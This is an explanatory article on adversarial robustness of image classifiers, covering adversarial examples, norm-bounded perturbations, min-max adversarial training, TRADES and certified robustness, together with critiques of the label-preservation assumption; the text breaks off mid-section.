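# Adversarial robustness as invariance to bounded input perturbations, and its critics

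## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. This property has been studied mostly in image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. Most researchers use a narrower technical definition, under which a classifier is robust if no change to the picture smaller than a set bound alters its answer. This definition grew out of two papers from 2013 and 2014 and is still in common use. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) considers only changes below a fixed size. Critics have objected to the definition for years, and much of their criticism is aimed at a premise about pictures and people that it depends on but that is seldom stated.

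### Images, classifiers and losses

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel is one number, its brightness, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1, and a colour pixel is three, for red, green and blue. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so we can measure the distance between two such pictures.

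A classifier, written f, gives every such point a label. A neural network does this by computing a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and returning the class with the highest one (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

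A loss function measures how wrong a network's answer is during training. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number the loss depends on, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. In training, the developer computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The same algorithm computes both gradients, so anyone who has the network and can train it can also attack it.

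Three collections of labelled images recur in the literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which are small, greyscale and described by 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck, each described by the 3,072 numbers worked out above. ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs. At a common working size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph takes 150,528 numbers.

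### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found a barely visible change for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet network, label correctly recognised photographs as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

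Random noise caused far fewer errors than these changes, even when the noise was larger. One small MNIST network misread only 1.64% of test digits, but changes that Szegedy and colleagues optimised against it, with an average size of 0.058, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 produced a 5% error rate. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. Other networks also misread the altered images fairly often, including networks trained on a different half of the data, so the weakness was not specific to a single training run.

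In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise from the linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had pointed to their extreme non-linearity. A purely linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every input moves by the same small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change then increases the sum, and the total shift is ε × n × m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255, about 0.031, the sum shifts by roughly 96 times m. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel.

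If deep networks behave in a roughly linear way around each image, the same trick should work on them, and it does. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation the attacker adds, making the altered image x + δ. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error of a simple linear classifier on MNIST to 99.9% with ε = 0.25. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The paper also contains the most reproduced picture in the field, in which an ImageNet network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per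 value, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

### How to measure the size of a change

"Small" needs a ruler, and in this field the ruler is a norm, a function that turns a perturbation into a single number for its size. Carlini and Wagner list the three in wide use:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that have changed, no matter by how much.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
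- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, no matter how many values have changed.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 bounds permit different kinds of perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values change by up to about 0.031, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by that much gives the maximum ℓ2 length within the bound, 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 0.009 per value, a little over two brightness steps, if the attacker spreads it evenly. The attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, from half to full brightness. An ℓ0 limit of ten lets the attacker change up to ten pixels by any amount.

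The norm ball of radius ε is the set of all altered images within distance ε of the original, and a definition's allowed set is the set of perturbations it permits. The usual radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets them at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Work on MNIST commonly uses an ℓ∞ radius as large as 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their similar radius of 0.25 by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read digits perturbed by that much.

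A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies a norm and a radius. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes both in the specification and adds that the norm ball is not a full theory of what looks similar to people. Carlini and Wagner had conceded much the same ten years earlier, when they used all three norms because other researchers did and declined to say which was best.

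### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

The term has a broad sense and a narrow one, and a good deal of the later argument comes from sliding between them.

In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake" (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017). This definition does not require the change to be small, or even require an original image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this sense and gives the example of spam images, which spammers compose from scratch to get past a filter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states it formally. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to x, with a separate verdict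 for inputs that people could not label. An adversarial example is then any input x* that someone has made so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y, where x is an image that the classifier f correctly labels as y.

The narrow sense is easier to use in practice because it does not involve O. Once someone has labelled x for the dataset, a computer can test millions of altered versions without further human input. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers settled on the narrow sense because the broad one would require a person to look at each new image.

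But f(x + δ) ≠ y establishes only that the classifier's answer differs from the label of the old image. To call that a mistake, one has to add that the old label is still right for the new image. This is the label-preservation assumption:

For every image x with correct label y, and every δ in the allowed set, O(x + δ) = O(x) = y.

The assumption that people would give every image in the ball the same label as x concerns the images and the people who look at them, not the classifier f, so no amount of training can make it true. A single altered image in the ball that people would call something else, or could no longer name, is enough to make it false for that x.

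Early papers on adversarial examples already assumed that a small perturbation leaves an image's correct label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to withstand small perturbations because such a perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image", though they later wrote, more carefully, that imperceptibly tiny ones do not "normally" do so. Goodfellow and colleagues, who also trained networks on altered images, described this training as replacing a human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. They argued that because an 8-bit image discards all differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, it would be irrational for a classifier to respond to them. The argument is sound for differences that small, but the standard radii for colour photographs are four and eight times as large, and at those sizes the assumption needs some other support.

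Invariance to bounded perturbations can conflict with correctness when a perturbation within the bound changes the true label. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of an MNIST "3" so that people read it as a "5", while staying within a radius that papers on ℓ0 robustness commonly report. A classifier that changes its answer to "5" agrees with people but fails the invariance test, while one that still answers "3" passes the test despite being wrong.

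### Ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it returns the unaltered image's correct label under every allowed perturbation. Since making no change is one of the allowed perturbations, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it can be much lower. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 radius. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's (2026) comparison, *VanillaBench*, was trained with methods designed for robustness and has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

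A ball in 3,072 dimensions has too many points to test, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Researchers instead attack each test image and count how many the model still classifies correctly. They may use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step many times and projects the result back into the ball after each one, or AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the leaderboard's scores. An attack can miss a perturbation that would change the model's answer, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a fragile model a high score. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three papers, between them, showed to be less robust than reported. Certified robustness, a mathematical proof that the answer stays constant throughout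 the ball, gives a lower bound.

All of these figures score the classifier against the original label, which is the correct label for the image before it was altered. The human label is the one people give to the altered image, so finding it requires asking them. Tramèr and colleagues showed their altered digits to a group of labellers and accepted a new label only when more than 70% of them agreed on it. Suppose a classifier gets 100 test images right and an attack then changes 40 of its answers, so its robust accuracy is 60%. Suppose also that people would agree with the classifier's new answer on ten of those 40 altered images, and would keep the original label on the other 60 images. The classifier then matches the human label on 70 of the altered images, but the benchmark counts ten of those matches as errors.

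Defenders of the bounded definition regard it as necessary but not sufficient, since a change too small to matter should not alter a classifier's answer. Critics with a background in security reply that real attackers seldom have reason to keep their changes small. Others object to measuring changes with norms, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a very large change in every norm. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a classifier to ignore all changes within the bound can teach it to ignore some that alter what the picture shows. Some critics would drop the bound and require a classifier to be right on any input that people can label.

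## The min-max definition and adversarial training

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the standard mathematical form of training a classifier to withstand bounded perturbations. They wrote it as a single optimisation problem and showed that solving it approximately gives networks real resistance to attack. Most later defences modify their method.

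### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here L is the loss function and E is the average over all the image-label pairs the classifier might meet, which developers estimate from the training images. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter the image before the network sees it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

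The min-max objective is easiest to read from the inside out. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximum is the network's highest loss on an image under any perturbation in S, and an attack tries to find the perturbation that produces it. E averages these worst losses over the images. Adversarial training attempts the outer minimization, which is to find the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

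A low inner maximum guarantees robustness to every attack restricted to S, including attacks not yet invented. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below 0.69 means the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. An attack cannot establish this guarantee because it may miss the true maximum, but certification methods can.

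Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of worst-case reasoning to Abraham Wald, a statistician who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Engineers and operations researchers later developed the field of robust optimisation around the same idea, choosing the design that does best when an uncertain quantity takes its worst value within a stated range. Here the uncertain quantity is the perturbation and the range is S.

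The min-max objective uses the worst perturbation of each image but averages the resulting losses over images. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, contrast it with a definition from robust optimisation, the maximally robust classifier, which classifies every training image correctly throughout the largest possible ball. The best model can differ between the two. Suppose there are two images and two classes, and under the worst perturbations one model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.55, while another gives 0.95 and 0.37. The first model classifies both images correctly and has an average loss of about 0.60. The second misclassifies one image but has an average loss of about 0.52, so it does better on the min-max objective.

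The definition also requires a choice of S. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look alike to people, and they used the ℓ∞ ball because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice. They left room for other choices, writing that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity are an important direction for future research".

### The fixed label

The inner maximisation perturbs the image x but keeps its original label y, so the loss compares the network's output on x + δ with y for every δ. An objective that measured correctness would instead use the human label of the perturbed image, giving the loss L(θ, x + δ, O(x + δ)). Replacing O(x + δ) with y is harmless if the label-preservation assumption holds for every δ in S, but wherever it fails, the objective penalises the network for giving the right answer.

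The problem is easy to see when the radius is very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is at least 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey one. The network is then trained to label the same grey square "cat" if the original picture showed a cat and "truck" if it showed a truck. Mądry and colleagues used this point to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, since no classifier could have achieved it against a competent attack. Faghri and colleagues show that as ε grows without bound, the best solution ignores the image and always predicts the most common label.

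A small radius can cause the same problem if the classes lie close together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into intervals of length ε, with the correct label alternating from one interval to the next. A classifier that labels every interval correctly makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But every input lies within ε of a neighbouring interval, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust accuracy of 50%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The example also violates the label-preservation assumption at every point, because the attacks on the perfect classifier move the input to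 a place where the other label is correct.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, we can solve the inner maximum exactly by hand. The two labels are +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds the products to get w·x, and outputs the sign of the sum. If y is the correct label, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the output is right.

A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin. Under an ℓ∞ bound, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, so input number i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets the full amount from every input at once by setting δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ). The worst margin is therefore

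y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Take w = (1, −2, 0.5), x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier is right. The sum ‖w‖₁ is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. The attacker lowers the first and third inputs by ε and raises the second by ε.

- At ε = 0.1, the altered input is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the margin is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. The answer is still right.
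- At ε = 0.2, the altered input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and the margin is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The answer is now wrong.

The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171. The attacker can change the answer exactly when the allowed radius is larger than this.

The result turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. The usual loss for such a classifier is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows, so the perturbation that gives the lowest margin also gives the highest loss. In the example the loss rises from 0.44 without an attack to 0.58 at ε = 0.1 and 0.74 at ε = 0.2. Training then only has to minimise the average of

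ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x)))

with no search for δ at all. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula and pointed out its resemblance to a familiar technique, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. In the adversarial version the penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin.

The penalty depends on the norm used to bound the perturbation. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) covers the ℓ2 case, where the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₂. For the weights above, ‖w‖₂ is about 2.29, so an ℓ2 attacker needs a radius of about 0.262.

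They also prove that if a linear classifier can separate the training data by a wide enough margin, and perturbations of every example are bounded by the same ℓ2 radius, long training on the min-max objective and long training on the ordinary loss converge to the same classifier. This classifier keeps the nearest training point as far from the boundary as possible. Adversarial training therefore has no benefit in this setting. Deep networks are different, because ordinary training leaves them with almost no robustness.

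### Many small weights

The formula also quantifies how small changes add up when an input has many dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier applies 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, to a CIFAR-10 image and has the same margin of 0.6 as before. Moving one pixel value from 0 to 1 shifts the margin by only 0.01. But ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, nearly nine times its value in the three-weight example, so the critical radius is 0.6/30.72, or about 0.02. This is about five brightness steps out of 255, well below the standard radius of eight.

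The effect depends on the norm. For the same classifier, ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, so an attacker with the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can lower the margin by about 0.28, which is not enough to change the prediction. The ℓ∞ bound allows a much larger change here because it limits each input coordinate separately, so the total change it allows grows with the number of coordinates.

It is less clear how well this linear explanation holds for deep networks. Most networks in use are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where lines cross region boundaries. The two images lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed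 more boundaries than lines in random directions did. This rules out the strict version of the explanation but not a looser one, since a function can still increase fairly steadily along a line that crosses many boundaries.

### The training loop

The inner maximum has no formula for a deep network. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Adversarial training instead approximates it with an attack. The loop below uses the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius ε of 8/255 and seven attack steps of size α = 2/255.

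1. Take a batch of labelled training images. For each image x, draw a random starting perturbation δ from the ball.
2. Keep the parameters θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Move every value of δ by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project δ back into the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball this just means clipping, so a value that has reached 9/255 goes back to 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken all seven steps.
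5. Now keep δ fixed. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ and change θ slightly to lower the loss.
6. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

Steps 1 to 4 are projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly misleading here because the attack climbs the loss, but climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. In symbols, each step is

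δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇ loss(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where proj stands for the projection and ∇ for the gradient with respect to δ.

Adversarial training with seven attack steps and one parameter update takes eight gradient computations per batch, while ordinary training takes one. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. Gowal and colleagues used ten attack steps and found no significant benefit from more. They warn that training with fewer than seven often produces a network whose gradients no longer help an attacker find perturbations that fool it, even though such perturbations still exist.

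The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the extreme case, which takes a single step of size ε from the original image. For the linear classifier above, it gives the exact worst perturbation. For a deep network, it is exact only if the loss stays linear throughout the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM-altered digits, which reduced its error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size and got error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the direction of the perturbation accounted for nearly all the benefit.

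Unfortunately this robustness was mostly robustness to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy on test images at the 8/255 radius:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones, which is suspicious. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains a clue to the label. One-step perturbations are so similar to one another that the network can learn to use this clue, an effect known as label leaking. The same network misclassified every image attacked with PGD. At smaller radii, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable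 substitute for PGD.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 of the loop treats δ as a constant, even though the best perturbation depends on θ and should change when θ does. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image and φ(θ) its maximum over δ. By Danskin's theorem, if g has a continuous gradient in θ and exactly one δ reaches the maximum, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g with δ held at that maximiser. Intuitively, moving δ slightly away from a maximum barely changes the loss, so the attacker's response to a tiny change in θ does not affect the gradient of φ.

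The linear example confirms this. With δ fixed at −ε · y · sign(w), the gradient of the margin with respect to w is yx − ε · sign(w). Differentiating the worst-case formula y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ directly gives the same result, as long as no weight is zero. If a weight is zero, every allowed value of the corresponding δᵢ gives the same margin, so the maximiser is not unique and the formula has a kink.

Neural networks fail the theorem's conditions in three ways. Mądry and colleagues discussed two of them. Common network components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks where the gradient jumps. They argued that training will practically never land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima and may miss the global one. They answered that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined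 to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply", but that the training works well in practice.

The original paper got the third failure wrong. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, Mądry and colleagues claimed that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that such a step can raise it, however small the step is. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a one-line counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let θ be a single number, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be g = θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. At that point every δ gives a loss of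 zero, so all of them tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative, which raises |θ|.

The mistake in the original proof is the inference that, because the worst loss rises when θ moves along the gradient, it must fall when θ moves the other way. That is true of a smooth function, but |θ| rises in both directions from zero.

Whether this matters in practice is uncertain. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points usually end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Similar losses need not be exactly equal, so the theorem could still hold at most points, although a small update might change which perturbation is the worst. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative update that takes several maximisers into account. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training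 did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Support for the shortcut therefore comes mainly from experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs falls steadily.

### The choice of loss

The objective also differs from what developers care about, which is whether the answer is wrong. That is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so the attack raises the cross-entropy as a smooth substitute. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), the paper behind Cevher's lecture, objects that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause an error, even when another allowed perturbation would.

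For example, suppose a classifier has three classes, and one perturbation reduces the correct class to a probability of 0.40 and leaves the other two at 0.30 each. The cross-entropy is 0.92, but the answer is still right. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one of the wrong classes 0.50. The answer is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation, so training on it misses the error that the second one causes.

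The proposed remedy gives the attacker and the network different goals, so the paper describes training as a non-zero-sum game. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises that class's score furthest above the correct one, then uses the most successful of these perturbations. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, solving this problem exactly will find one. The network still trains on cross-entropy. Cevher reports that this version avoids robust overfitting, a common problem in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while training continues. The remedy aims to improve the attack's search of the allowed set and leaves the ball and the fixed label unchanged.

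### The evidence from 2017

Before this work, many researchers expected the inner problem to be intractable. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, so a gradient method could easily get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different points, typically about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with none far above the rest.

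They concluded that PGD is close to the best possible attack that uses only gradients. This is their "first-order adversary" conjecture, so called because gradients are first derivatives. If it is right, a network that withstands PGD will also withstand every other attack that uses only gradients. They compared this to modern cryptography, which is designed to resist only attackers with limited computing power.

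The conjecture does not exclude an isolated peak that gradients rarely lead to, and Mądry called this the key caveat in *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk from the same year. Gradients soon proved misleading on the MNIST network that he and his colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. PGD with an ℓ2 bound found almost no adversarial examples, even at a radius of 4.5. They doubted this result because perturbations that large would change what the digit is. An attack that uses only the network's answers, and no gradients, then showed that the network was much weaker under ℓ2 than PGD had suggested.

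The likely cause was in the network's first layer. Only three of its 32 filters were still active, and each had a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than apply a brightness threshold to each pixel. A threshold removes small changes to dark pixels, which defends well against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also masks the gradient that PGD needs. Accuracy dropped sharply when ε went slightly above the 0.3 used in training, and Mądry and colleagues suspected that the thresholds were tuned to that exact value. The solution was apparently specific to black-and-white digits and that bound. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more smoothly as ε grew.

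Network size matters a great deal in adversarial training because a boundary that separates whole balls has to be more complicated than one that separates points. The smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Gowal and colleagues, who trained more than 150 robust models, also found that larger models are more robust.

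The gain on attacked training images was far larger. The average loss on them fell from 1.11 in the narrower network to 0.02 in the wide one, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label. The wide network had therefore almost solved the min-max problem on its training images, yet it still failed on more than half of the attacked test images. Better optimisation could not have closed that gap, because the network needed to learn robustness that carries over to new images.

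Mądry and colleagues' main results were a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 46% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both figures depend on the strength of the attack. On MNIST, the network scored 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. They called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and published the networks with an invitation to break them. Later scores on the public leaderboard are much higher.

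### Separating accuracy from invariance: TRADES

The min-max objective combines two demands, since the network has to be right about the image and also has to keep its answer throughout the ball. Zhang and colleagues separated them. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation could move across the decision boundary, changing the classifier's answer.

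Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show that the two parts can differ in size. Under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of about 40.3%, for a total of 53%. Most of its errors were therefore on images that it classified correctly until they were perturbed.

Zhang and colleagues turned the identity into a training method, TRADES, with one term for each kind of error. In the form that Gowal and colleagues use, the loss for an image is

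L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they diverge. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises the largest change in the network's output that a permitted perturbation can cause. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. Raising it increases robustness but usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

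The training loop stays almost the same, except that the attack in the inner step now raises the divergence instead of the loss against y. The attack cannot start from x, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to x first.

Their best CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.3%. Compared with standard adversarial training, TRADES lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 points and raised robust accuracy by almost 10, from 47.04% to 56.61%. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks with both methods in the same way and tested them with stronger attacks, the gap in robust accuracy shrank to about 1 point, with 51.91% for TRADES and 50.80% for standard adversarial training. They stopped training each network when its robust accuracy on held-out images peaked. Earlier work had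 found that this step alone improves standard adversarial training about as much as switching to TRADES does.

The second term does not contain y, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. This makes TRADES the plainest statement of robustness as invariance, because the term rewards the network for giving the same output throughout the ball, whether or not that output is correct. TRADES still assumes, in a different form, that perturbations in S preserve the label. If a perturbation in S turns a 3 into a 5, the first term trains the network to classify the original as a 3, and the second penalises it for giving a different output for the 5.

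## The case for bounded invariance

Defenders of the bounded definition present it as a minimum standard, and as a problem clear enough that researchers can test solutions automatically and sometimes prove that they work. Few of them think that real attackers stay within a norm ball.

### A necessary condition

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness within a ball a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for robustness in general. If a real attacker can make every change in the allowed set S and others, any perturbation in S that fools the classifier is also available to that attacker. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy over S therefore has at most 60% accuracy against the stronger attacker.

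This inference still holds when the test is weak, since a weak test can only overstate robust accuracy and the score remains an upper bound on accuracy against the attacker. The attacker may have better options outside the ball, so the score is never a lower bound.

The inference does depend on some facts about the attacker and the images:

- The attacker must be able to make every change in S. Someone who uploads an image file can set each pixel value exactly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot, so a failure inside the ball may be out of this attacker's reach.
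- The attacker must be able to find the perturbation. Benchmarks usually assume full access to the network. An attacker without it has to rely on repeated queries, or on perturbations that fool a similar network.
- The perturbation must leave the correct label unchanged. If people would agree with the classifier's new answer, the benchmark records a failure but the attacker has achieved nothing.

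The last condition is the label-preservation assumption again, and where it fails, passing the test is not necessary for being right.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to study robustness even when nobody is attacking. On some tasks a network is more accurate than people, yet an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing, well below that of the least informed person. This suggests that people and networks reach their answers in different ways, and that robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not. The difference is not absolute, since people who see an image only briefly also seem to be fooled by some adversarial examples.

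### Labels without labellers

The fixed label also saves a great deal of human labelling. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images and attacked each one with ten gradient steps. A single pass through that data produces about three billion altered images, more than any team could show to people.

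The search for attacks is also automatic, and Rando and colleagues note that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed human attackers. But nobody looks at the results, so if a perturbation does change what a picture shows, neither the training nor the benchmark will reveal it.

### Proofs of robustness

A bounded set of perturbations also makes proof possible. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave a method that works for networks of any size. It starts from an ordinary network f and builds a new classifier g around it. To label an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer:

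g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

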